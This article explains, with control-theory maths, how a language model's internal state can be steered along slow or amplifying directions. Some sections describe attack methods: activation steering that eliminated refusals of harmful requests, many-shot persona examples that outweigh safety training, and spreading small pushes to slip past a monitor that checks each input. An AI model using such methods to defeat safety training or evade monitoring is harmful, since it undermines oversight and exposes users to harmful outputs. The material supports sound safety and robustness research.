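# Adversarial steering of a model's internal state along slow directions

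## Internal states and slow directions

A neural network that processes text has an internal state, a set of numbers that it computes from what it has read so far and that determine what it does next. Adversarial steering means pushing that state so that the network behaves as an attacker wants. Most small pushes fade as the network keeps computing, but pushes in some directions may fade so slowly that many small ones add up. The question is whether an attacker can use these slow directions to change the network's behaviour with little effort.

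The accumulation view is that slow directions help an attacker, because a series of small, harmless-looking pushes along them can carry the state a long way. The amplification view is that the easiest attacks use other directions, along which the network magnifies a small push within a few steps. A more sceptical view is that experiments which change the state directly are weak evidence of what an attacker can do by sending text.

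### The state and its update

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A recurrent network, the older design, reads them one at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory called its hidden state. At each token, it replaces the hidden state with a new one computed from the old state and the token. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, but their update is linear in that memory.

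The transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so information stays there until a later layer deletes it. This is a reason to expect slow directions in transformers, but it doesn't guarantee them, since Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what they read.

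One equation covers all of these designs:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the input at that step, and f is the rule fixed by training. The definition of a "step" is important, and it depends on the network and the question.

### How long a push lasts

Suppose something displaces the state by a small amount δ. One step later the displacement is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. That entry tells how much the i-th number of the next state changes when the j-th number of the present state changes slightly. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor. If J stays the same from step to step, a displacement of size d along that direction has size |λ|ᵏd after k steps. (Negative and complex eigenvalues also flip or rotate the displacement,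 but only |λ| matters for how long it lasts.)

Setting |λ|ᵏ equal to e^(−k/τ) gives the time constant τ = −1/ln|λ|, the number of steps a displacement takes to shrink to 1/e (about 37%) of its original size.

| λ | Time constant τ, in steps | Left of one push after 10 steps | Total from a push of size 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | levels off at 2 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | levels off at 100 |
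| 1 | infinite | 100% | grows without limit |

A slow direction is one whose eigenvalue has magnitude just below one, like the 0.99 in the table. If the magnitude is exactly one, the direction is marginally stable, and a displacement along it neither decays nor grows. If the magnitude is above one, the displacement grows. There is no natural cut-off for "slow", because a time constant of 100 steps is very long in a network with 12 layers but short in a conversation of 50,000 tokens. The table does not show how much input effort each push takes.

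Exact marginal stability is fragile. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two model neurons that inhibit each other. Each neuron's activity decays towards zero and is raised by an input equal to 1 minus the other neuron's activity. Any pair of non-negative activities that sums to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and these pairs form a line segment. A state moved along the segment stays at its new position, while a displacement off the segment shrinks to about 14% of its size in one unit of time. Such a line of equilibria is called a line attractor, and it can store a number indefinitely as a position on the line.

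Almost any small change to the connection strengths destroys a line of equilibria, leaving either one stable point or two stable points with an unstable one between them. Yet a curve close to the old line survives as a slow manifold. The state still returns to that curve quickly and then creeps along it, and smaller changes make the creep slower. Ságodi and colleagues explain the curve's survival with a theorem of Fenichel's, which requires that the change be small enough, that the original set of equilibria be bounded, and that the pull towards it be strong everywhere. When they randomly perturbed a six-neuron model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading, a ring of equilibria collapsed into between 2 and 12 isolated points, but the ring persisted as a slow manifold. So in a trained network one should expect eigenvalues near one and a slow creep, and hardly ever an exact line of equilibria.

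### A network that counts good and bad words

The clearest example in language processing comes from small recurrent networks. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews to tell positive from negative. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates on its memory, trained on Yelp reviews.

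They first looked for states that the trained network leaves unchanged when it receives an empty input. To find them, they minimised q = (1/N)‖h − F(h, 0)‖², the average squared change per unit in one step, where h is the hidden state, F the update and N the number of units. They started the search from many states that the network visits while processing real reviews, and kept every result with q below 10⁻⁸. This threshold admits very slow points as well as exact fixed points. The search gave about 500 points for each architecture.

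Those points lay along a single curve, which lined up with the direction from which the network computes its verdict. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each point. Nearly all directions decayed fast, but the slowest had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. At the end of an average Yelp review, which is about 175 words long, the first word still has about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two. The researchers call the curve an *approximate* line attractor because the state falls quickly onto it and then barely moves without further evidence.

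Words supply the evidence. "Amazing" and "great" moved the state towards the positive end of the curve, "bad" and "horrible" moved it towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly moved it at all. Near a fixed point the lasting effect of a word u, k tokens after it arrives, is

λᵏ r (ℓᵀ J_inp u)

where J_inp is the matrix of the state's sensitivity to the input, r is the slow direction, and ℓ is the matching left eigenvector, which measures how much of the word's immediate effect enters that direction. For neutral words the term in brackets is near zero. The formula has a consequence for anyone who wants to steer such a network: an input can displace the state a lot when it arrives and still leave nothing behind, if its effect misses ℓ. In nearly all cases, the researchers concluded, the network was simply counting positive and negative words.

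Counting good and bad words can't handle "not bad", and the LSTM did somewhat better on Yelp than a word-counting baseline (95.05% against 93.37%). In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) traced the advantage over counting to fast directions in the state of a GRU, another gated recurrent network. Words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the slow line, and it returns over 5 to 10 tokens, with mean time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens in the two main directions. While the state is off the line, the next word has a different effect, so a negative word after "not" counts for less or even in the review's favour. When they removed those fast directions from the state at every step, the network lost its ability to handle context but still added up good and bad words. The position on the slow line stores the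 running verdict, but a brief push in a fast direction determines which way the next word moves it. These results give some support to both the accumulation view and the amplification view.

The linear approximation has limits even in these small networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that it had an error of around 10% in predicting the next state, and that over many steps the errors built up and its trajectory diverged from the true one. The linearised network was also a much worse classifier than the original. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, add that the method isn't guaranteed to work and that it is often unclear which fixed point to linearise around. They also point out that the theorem that justifies linearising applies only to fixed points with no eigenvalue of magnitude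 one, which excludes the marginally stable case, though they think this hasn't mattered much in practice.

### Layers, tokens and turns

In a recurrent network of this kind, "step" means "token". A transformer's state could change along at least three sequences: the layers that process each token (layer time), the tokens of the text (token time), and the turns of a conversation (turn time).

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, criticizes control-theoretic accounts for routinely conflating the pass through the layers, which is deterministic and finite, with the random process that generates tokens. Pakniyat's third index counts switches between generating text and waiting for an outside tool, whose output is then added to the context all at once. A user's next message arrives in much the same way, so this index is close to turn time. Farid (2026),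 in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, also distinguishes three kinds of time in language models, but they are layers, generation and training. Training time is not relevant here because the weights do not change while the model generates.

Layer time is the easiest to study. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector of 4,096 numbers, through the model's 32 layers as if it were a physical system moving through time. They noted that transformers lack the built-in dynamics in time that recurrent networks have. The analogy is also imperfect because each layer has its own weights, so f changes at each step. Farid points out that the process stops after a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100, so ideas about long-run behaviour, such as attractors, need finite-time replacements.

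Token time raises a harder problem, which is to say what the state is. In each layer a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. Later tokens compare themselves with the keys to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, and then take a weighted average of the values. The model stores all these keys and values in a cache. Pakniyat proves that the cache is an exact internal state: together with the next token it determines both the next cache and the prediction that follows, with no need to consult the earlier text again. *Bottlenecked Transformers* and other work had already used the same description. (*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the model's memory and each new token as the input.)

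Unlike a recurrent memory, this state grows with each token. In GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, each token adds 18,432 numbers. The model never revises existing entries, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. A displacement in the cache therefore doesn't decay while its token remains in the context window, though the attention that later tokens give it can fade. Because the new state has more entries than the old one, the Jacobian of this update isn't square and has no eigenvalues. To define a time constant in token time, a researcher has to track a fixed-size summary of the state, such as the residual stream at the newest position.

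Farid reaches a similar conclusion. The state in generation is the whole context, which keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier value, and claims about attractors in generation are claims about the recent tokens. Pakniyat avoids this growth by cutting the context to a fixed window. This makes the set of possible states finite, so a model that always picks the likeliest token must eventually repeat itself. For GPT-2 small, the number of possible full windows has more than 4,800 digits, so the guarantee has no practical bearing on a conversation. Farid also grades how well each dynamical concept fits each clock. For slow manifolds and other long-lived states in layer time, there is a proof in a simplified model of attention. For generation, the entry is "long coherent stretches before drift", which Farid marks as a conjecture.

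A direction can thus be slow in one kind of time and fast in another. Suppose a push to the residual stream after layer 10 has vanished by layer 20. It was fast in layer time, but the layers in between computed keys and values from the displaced stream, and those stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. The reverse also happens. A push may survive to the last layer and shift the probabilities without changing which token comes out, then matter little because later tokens don't attend to that position. In turn time, a push to the activations that never altered the text disappears completely if the service discards the cache between turns and rebuilds it from the text.

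Even for Mamba, whose memory has a fixed size, it matters whether decay rates are measured across tokens or across layers. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) distinguishes the decay rates of the state-space memory from those of the complete block, whose Jacobian runs from one layer to the next. Any spectrum measured in a language model needs the same distinction before it can count as evidence about conversations.

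### What an attacker can touch

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, including the weights. Black-box attackers have little or none and work through the ordinary interface, and gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST separately lists what attackers can control: their own queries, outside material the model will read, such as web pages, or the model's parameters.

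For slow directions the line that matters most is between reading or changing the activations and only sending text. An attacker with white-box access of this kind can use activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. In the equation that amounts to an extra term:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

The vector w(t) can have any direction and size, at any layer and token. An attacker with text-only access has no w(t) and can move the state only by choosing each token u(t) from a finite vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 small. Planting a document for the model to read also counts as text-only access.

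Text-only attackers also cannot intervene between layers. Their tokens enter at the first layer and the rest of the pass runs without further input from them, so repeated small pushes along a direction that is slow in layer time require white-box access. Attackers have more control in token time, but how much depends on who chooses the tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats each new token as the action in a controlled process. Pakniyat calls generation uncontrolled, because the model samples its own tokens and receives no outside input until it stops. Both descriptions fit a chat, where the attacker writes the prompts, the model writes the replies, and all of it goes into the cache.

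Many attackers can access the weights of some models but can only send text to others. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients and Jacobians. NIST notes that adversarial text researchers found this way on open models also worked on other models, so attackers can feasibly use open-weight models to develop attacks on closed systems that accept only text.

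## What it costs to push a system along a slow direction

The effect of a push along a slow direction lasts, so an attacker can build a large displacement out of small pushes. This can still take a lot of effort, depending on how strongly each input moves the state in that direction, how many steps the attacker has, and how much the output depends on the resulting state. For a linear system, control theory gives the required effort exactly.

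### The least energy that reaches a target

Suppose the state starts at rest, at zero, and changes by the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The matrix A carries the state forward by one step, and B converts the attacker's input u(t) into a displacement. A neural network doesn't obey this rule, but it has a linear approximation around any state it passes through. Kim and Bassett (2019) explain in *Linear Dynamics & Control of Brain Networks* that A is then the Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of the update with respect to the state, and B holds the derivatives with respect to the input. They add that the approximation is good only for small deviations. In this approximation, x is the deviation from the path the network would have followed without the attacker.

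A state is reachable in T steps if some sequence of inputs takes the system there from rest, and the system is controllable in T steps if every state is reachable. Applying the rule T times gives the final state:

x(T) = Bu(T−1) + ABu(T−2) + … + A^(T−1)Bu(0)

The earliest input passes through A most often, so it has had the most time to fade or grow. In short form this is x(T) = CU, where U stacks the inputs into one long vector, latest first, and C = [B, AB, …, A^(T−1)B]. The controllability Gramian is C times its transpose. With a prime for the transpose,

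W = CC' = BB' + ABB'A' + … + A^(T−1)BB'(A')^(T−1)

Every state is reachable exactly when W has an inverse.

The control energy is the sum of the squared input sizes, U'U. To arrive at a target d, the attacker needs CU = d, which usually has many solutions. One of them is U* = C'W⁻¹d, because CC'W⁻¹d = d. Any other solution equals U* + V for some V with CV = 0, which means that V spends energy without changing the final state. U* and V are also perpendicular, since V'U* = (CV)'W⁻¹d = 0, so the energy of their sum is the energy of U* plus the energy of V. No solution can therefore be cheaper than U*, and U* costs

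E = d'W⁻¹d

If d has length one and lies along an eigenvector of W, the energy needed to push the system to d is 1 divided by the eigenvalue. The states reachable with at most one unit of energy form an ellipsoid that is long in the directions that require little energy and thin in those that require a lot.

A controllable system can still take a great deal of energy to move in some directions. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives the example of a chain of nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next and keeps nothing. An outsider can push only the first node. Every state of the chain is reachable, but the push halves at every link, so moving the tenth node by 1 takes a push of 512, or 262,144 units of energy. The paper also proves a bound for systems with many fast modes and few inputs. If a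 system has one input and 20 modes with perpendicular eigenvectors and eigenvalues of 0.5 or less, then moving it by 1 in some direction takes at least 200 billion units of energy, however long the attack lasts.

That bound applies to the direction that takes the most energy, and an attacker can choose an easier one. In *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram distinguish attacks from random faults because attackers use what they know about a system to do the most damage, stay least visible or spend the least effort. The minimum energy is therefore a sensible measure of the effort an attack takes, provided the attacker knows A and B, which someone with white-box access can compute.

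### Time, coupling and the size of each push

Now take a single mode, with x(t+1) = λx(t) + bu(t). The number b says how strongly the input couples to the mode. The Gramian is a geometric series:

W = b²(1 + λ² + … + λ^(2T−2)) = b²(1 − λ^(2T)) / (1 − λ²)

Moving the state by 1 costs 1/W.

| Steps available | Fast mode: λ = 0.5, b = 1 | Slow mode: λ = 0.99, b = 1 | Slow, weakly coupled: λ = 0.99, b = 0.2 |
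|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.51 |

With 50 steps and equal coupling, pushing the system along the fast mode takes about 24 times as much energy as pushing it along the slow one. With one step, both take the same energy because nothing has had time to decay, so slowness helps only an attacker who can act over many steps. As the attack gets longer, the energy needed for the fast mode stops falling almost at once, because the effect of any push more than a few steps old has decayed away. The energy needed for the slow mode keeps falling until the attack has lasted a few hundred steps, then levels off at 1 − λ², or about 0.02. In the marginally stable case, where λ = 1, an attack of T steps takes energy 1/T, which never levels off.

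The least-effort attacks on the two modes also differ in how they spread their pushes over time. The best attack on the fast mode concentrates its pushes in the last few steps. The final push is 0.75, the one before it is 0.375, and the earlier ones soon become negligible. For the slow mode, the best 50 pushes rise gradually from 0.019 to 0.031, so no single push stands out.

This matters if the defender inspects pushes one at a time. If a monitor blocks every push larger than ε, an attacker who pushes by ε on each of T steps can still move a mode by bε(1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ). With b = 1 and T = 50, that is 39.5ε for the slow mode and 2ε for the fast one.

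Weak coupling can cancel the slow mode's advantage. In the last column of the table, inputs move the slow mode a fifth as much as the fast one, and pushing the slow mode over 50 steps takes slightly more energy. A longer attack restores only part of the advantage, and if the coupling is more than about six times weaker, the slow mode takes more energy no matter how long the attack lasts. When each push is capped, though, the slow mode still moves four times as far as the fast one at a fifth of the coupling, and it loses its lead only when the coupling is about 20 times weaker. The case for the accumulation view is therefore stronger against a defender who judges each input by itself than against one who adds up the total effort.

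How well a network's inputs couple to its slow modes depends on training. In the review classifiers, opinion words coupled well to the slow direction because that direction stored the verdict. Coupling could be much weaker for a slow direction that stores something the input seldom changes, and no theorem rules out either case.

Studies of other networks have also found that control takes more energy when activity decays faster. In *A practical guide to methodological considerations* (2019), Karrer, Kim and colleagues built linear models of the brain from scans of ten adults' nerve tracts, and when they made activity in the models decay faster, the minimum control energy rose. They caution that such models assume linearity, constant dynamics and no noise. Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems*, likewise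 report that fast modes take more energy to control than slow ones. In numerical experiments, they also found that the energy depends on how the network's connections are arranged, and is lower when the controlled nodes send out more than they receive.

### A cheap route with no slow direction

That arrangement has a mathematical counterpart called non-normality. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and if its eigenvalues are all below one in size, every displacement shrinks at every step. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not perpendicular. Its displacements must also die out in the end if the eigenvalues are below one, but some of them grow first. A small example has two coordinates:

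x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 10x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t)

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the system has no slow mode. Suppose the attacker can push only the second coordinate, and pushes it by 0.1. One step later, the first coordinate has moved by 1. The push uses 0.1², or 0.01, units of energy, which is a third of the energy needed to move the slow mode by 1 in 50 steps. The amplifying system needs two steps, one for the push to change the second coordinate and one for that change to affect the first. Moving the slow mode by 1 in two steps would take 0.51 units.

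The Gramian W gives the same answer. Lindmark and Altafini prove that the least energy needed to move coordinate i to 1, wherever the other coordinates end up, is 1/Wᵢᵢ. Here W₁₁ is 100 after two steps, so the least energy is 0.01. An attacker who also wants the second coordinate back at zero can follow the first push with another of −0.05, which raises the total energy to 0.0125.

The first coordinate stays at 1 for one more step, then falls to 0.75 and 0.5. Ten steps after the push, 2% of the displacement is left, while a displacement along the slow mode would have kept 90%. *Failure of linear control in noisy coupled map lattices* describes this pattern in general terms as transient growth followed by eventual exponential decay.

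The eigenvalues of a non-normal system don't show how much it amplifies a push, as *Latent resonances in oscillator networks* (2026) also notes, so a defender who lists only the eigenvalues will miss the amplification. In the chain of nodes, every eigenvalue of the matrix is zero whether each node passes on half its value or double, but with doubling, a push on the first node arrives at the tenth 512 times larger.

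The factor of 10 in the example is arbitrary. With a factor of 1, the attack would take 1 unit of effort in two steps, about twice as much as pushing along the slow mode. Whether a displacement "grows" also depends on the units. If x₁ is measured on a scale 20 times coarser, the 10 becomes 0.5 and no displacement grows. In the oscillator networks of *Latent resonances in oscillator networks*, damping likewise prevents any displacement from growing when its size is measured by stored energy. The effort an attack takes doesn't change with the units, as long as the input and the required change in output stay the same. The useful comparison is between effort and change in behaviour, and it has to come from measurements, such as those of non-normality in language models.

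The two mechanisms can also work together, with amplification making the displacement large and slow decay making it last. Suppose the first coordinate's decay factor is 0.99 instead of 0.5 and everything else stays the same. The same push of 0.1 now moves the first coordinate to nearly 1.9, and the displacement then fades over about 100 steps. An attacker who can find such a combination has no reason to spread the attack over many steps, and a monitor that looks for gradual accumulation would register only one small push.

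### When a slow direction is a cheap route to changed behaviour

So far the target has been a state, but an attacker wants a change in behaviour. Let the output depend on the mode through y = cx, and suppose that the behaviour changes if the output has shifted by Δ at a moment s steps after the attacker's inputs have carried the state to its target. The least energy is then

E = Δ²(1 − λ²) / (b² c² λ^(2s) (1 − λ^(2T)))

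A slow direction is a cheap route if four things hold together:

- **Input coupling (b):** the inputs available to the attacker move the state along it.
- **Time (T):** the attacker can keep pushing for many steps, ideally about as many as the mode's time constant.
- **Persistence (λ^s):** the displacement survives until the behaviour depends on it.
- **Effect on output (c):** the behaviour does depend on it, strongly enough for an affordable displacement to matter.

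These terms multiply, so good values for three of them can't rescue an attack in which the fourth is close to zero.

Slow directions have their clearest advantage when an effect must outlast the attack. With b and c equal to 1, if the output depends on the state 50 steps after the pushing ends, the effort needed for a shift of 1 rises from 0.031 to 0.086 for the slow mode and by a factor of about 10³⁰ for the fast mode. An attacker could avoid this increase by continuing to push. Holding a mode at 1 takes an effort of (1 − λ)² per step, which is 0.0001 for the slow mode and 0.25 for the fast one. The amplifying system also takes little effort to hold, about 0.0006 per step, but the attacker has to keep pushing.

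A defender may also counteract the attack. Börner and Steinke (2021), in *Measuring LTI System Resilience against Adversarial Disturbances*, give the attacker and the defender separate input matrices, and so separate Gramians. They then compare the least energy needed to displace the system with the least energy needed to undo the displacement, in the worst case for the defender. Their test system is three pendulums joined by springs, with a characteristic time of about 15 seconds. An attacker who pushed the left pendulum needed 6.79 times as much energy as a defender who controlled the same pendulum. When the defender controlled only the middle pendulum, with nothing else changed, the attacker needed 0.04 times as much energy as the defender. Over very short periods, the input matrices alone determined the result, and over very long ones, the pendulums came to rest without the defender's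 help.

A separate matrix, the observability Gramian, measures how much each direction of the state contributes to later outputs. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses both Gramians to shrink state-space layers. It ranks directions by a combined score, the Hankel singular value, which is large only if inputs can excite a direction and outputs depend on it, and removes the lowest-ranked ones. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) makes a similar division for Mamba. A token's influence depends both on how long its effect persists in the memory, which is all that slowness measures, and on how much the memory then affects the output.

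All of these quantities can change while a network runs. In *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), Moon calculates both Gramians for networks of a few neurons, linearised around one input at a time. When an input drives the activation functions into their flat regions, the hidden neurons become harder to excite and a different group of them dominates the response. These are toy networks, but the reason applies more generally, because b and c are derivatives and their values depend on the point where they are taken. An attacker who has measured good coupling at one state may therefore lose it as the system moves toward the target.

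Energy is also a better measure of difficulty for some attackers than for others. Someone who injects vectors into the activations has a reason to keep them small, because large ones tend to ruin the text the model generates. Words have no comparable size, and a rare token may produce a large displacement with no extra effort from the person who types it. There may also be no token that produces the displacement the formula specifies, so which states a prompt can reach has to be determined separately.

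### How close transformer layers come to linear

All of these prices assume that the effects of pushes add up and that a push twice as large has twice the effect. In layer time, there is fairly good evidence that this is nearly true for small pushes. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, model the residual stream at the last token position as

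z(k+1) = φₖ(z(k)) + u(k)

where φₖ is layer k and u(k) is a vector that the experimenter adds. This is activation steering with the best possible coupling, because B is the identity matrix and the experimenter can push in any direction. Since each layer has its own Jacobian, products of different matrices replace the powers of A in the Gramian.

If a layer were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every prompt. Skifstad and colleagues therefore sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and compared them in pairs. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the dominant output directions of two Jacobians line up, with more weight on the directions the layer stretches most. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, the scores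 were more even, around 0.5 in the middle layers. All these scores were well above those of random matrices, and three other models gave similar results.

So the layers are similar from prompt to prompt, though a constant matrix would score higher than 0.5. The test compares only the few directions that each layer stretches most, because the score becomes uninformative when it includes too many. It may therefore miss slow directions, which a layer leaves almost unchanged.

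Skifstad and colleagues also proved that the distance between the steered state and its intended path stays below a limit as errors build up across layers. The limit depends on the initial distance and on each layer's linearisation error, which grows with the square of the displacement. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the distance stayed below the limit at every layer. They estimated the size of the errors from samples, so the limit is not a guarantee. When they used jailbreak-style prompts or switched languages, the kind of input an attacker would choose, the linearisation errors grew and the limit became looser, although the steering remained stable.

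Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested the energy formula more directly. For ten text-classification tasks, they found a direction in each layer of GPT-2 that separated the two classes, such as toxic and harmless comments. They held the other tokens fixed and built a linear model with only 32 dimensions to predict how much a small push in each layer would shift the final score. Then they made the same pushes in the real network and measured the shifts. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured effects ranked the layers almost identically, with a mean rank correlation of 0.995, compared with 0.81 in the medium GPT-2 and 0.77 in the smallest.

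If hₖ is the predicted effect of a unit push in layer k, the minimum energy needed to shift the score by Δ is Δ²/(h₁² + h₂² + …), with each layer's push proportional to its hₖ. This is the minimum-energy solution derived above, applied to an output instead of a state. In the real GPT-2-large, this schedule used the least energy, or tied for the least, in every comparison. Equal pushes in all layers typically took two to five times as much energy, and a push in the last layer alone often took ten times as much. Spreading the push over many layers does save energy, as the accumulation view predicts. But single pushes in early layers often took even more energy, by factors of ten to several thousand, and on some tasks the effect of a push rose steadily towards the last layers. These results are hard to reconcile with a direction that simply preserves whatever an attacker adds to it. However,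 the concept directions differ from layer to layer, so the early pushes may have missed an existing slow direction.

Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their model as local, meaning that it holds near the path the network takes for a given prompt. They tested it with small pushes on one family of old models. Neither team tested linearity over long stretches of generated text, where an attacker would have the most steps. Linear approximations of the small sentiment networks became inaccurate over many tokens, so linearity may not hold there either.

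Skifstad and colleagues applied a standard engineering method, the linear-quadratic regulator, to their linear model. The regulator chooses the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of the squared distance from a target and the squared size of the pushes. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer and gives each layer a matrix that converts the current error into a push. Because the Jacobians are similar across prompts, they could compute the matrices once and reuse them. Their target was a chosen level of a feature, such as toxicity. They located the feature by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for another.

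The method cut toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.64% to 1.12% in Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen2.5-32B it raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 83 to 75. These results are weaker evidence for linearity than they look, because a simpler controller that aimed at the same targets without Jacobians did nearly as well in several models and did better when the targets were mild. The linear model was useful at strong targets, where the simpler controller reduced the text to repetition.

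The same method can remove safety behaviour. When Skifstad and colleagues steered at the last token position to suppress refusals, refusals of 104 harmful requests fell to zero in all five models they tried. But the models did not always comply. In Gemma-2-9B, only 14% of the replies counted as successful attacks, because the model stopped refusing without addressing the request. Steering at every token position raised that figure to 77%. The researchers suspect that not refusing and complying have related but distinct representations. If so, steering at the last position moved the state to its target, but along a direction that had too little effect on compliance.

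## The view that small pushes add up

The small networks that classify reviews keep a running total of good and bad words. On the accumulation view, large language models do something similar with evidence about what kind of answer a text calls for. Safety training has made bad behaviour very unlikely, so one example of it in a prompt changes almost nothing. But each example has a small effect that lasts, and these effects add up until they outweigh the training. An attacker can then succeed by using enough ordinary examples.

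### Belief as a running total

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose a prompt contains N exchanges in which an assistant answers as a ruthless person would, followed by a new question. Either the text calls for that persona or it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on the persona after reading the examples are the odds before reading them, multiplied by how much likelier the examples are if the text does call for it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds its own amount. Bigelow and colleagues call the resulting probability the model's belief, which here means only how strongly its answers favour the persona. Their formula is

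log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. For behaviour that safety training discourages, b is well below zero.

The term γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the examples. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would weight them equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Later examples influence language models less, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the n-th example adds A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Over N examples, these amounts sum to roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ stands for A/(1−α). The formula covers prompts in which every example fits the persona. Under the same assumptions, an example that contradicted the persona would count as evidence against it.

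The term a·m is the effect of activation steering, where m is the strength of the added vector. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the persona as a direction d, and that the log-odds rise in proportion to how far the state lies along d. Adding m times d then raises the log-odds by m times the squared length of d, whatever the prompt contains. Real steering vectors only approximate d, so the researchers estimate a from the data.

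The probability of a persona-like answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve as the log-odds rise. It passes 50% when the log-odds reach zero, and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, which are illustrative values. The log-odds without steering are then −6 + √N.

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +2 |
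|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The crossover comes at 36 examples, because the evidence has to make up a deficit of 6 units and √36 is 6. Steering worth +2 reduces the deficit to 4, which takes 16 examples to make up. Safety training that lowered b to −12 would raise the crossover to 144. Doubling the deficit therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, but enough examples can still produce the behaviour.

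This is the strongest case for the accumulation view. After nine examples, half of the necessary evidence is in place, but the model gives the unwanted answer less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests it with short prompts will see hardly any change and may conclude that it is robust. Between the 25th and the 49th example, the probability of that answer rises from 27% to 73%, although each of those examples adds less evidence than any of the first nine did.

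### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each set, they put between 0 and 128 persona-matching examples before the question, drew 100 random sequences for each number of examples, and repeated everything at different steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 725 average probabilities per set, to which they fitted the formula's four constants.

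They then left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing average probabilities from the rest. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and at 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. For the crossover point, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, in the same order. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for the probabilities, and it began to match the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker (0.87) for traits such as openness, which the model is biased towards from the start.

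The correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but every fit included data for every number of examples. They therefore show that the formula can fill in missing steering strengths, not that it can predict what a longer prompt will do. The data are also averages over 100 prompts, so a particular conversation may differ from them. The effect of steering was predictable only over a limited range. With very strong steering, the answers drifted towards 50/50 even when the prompt was full of examples, and in one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

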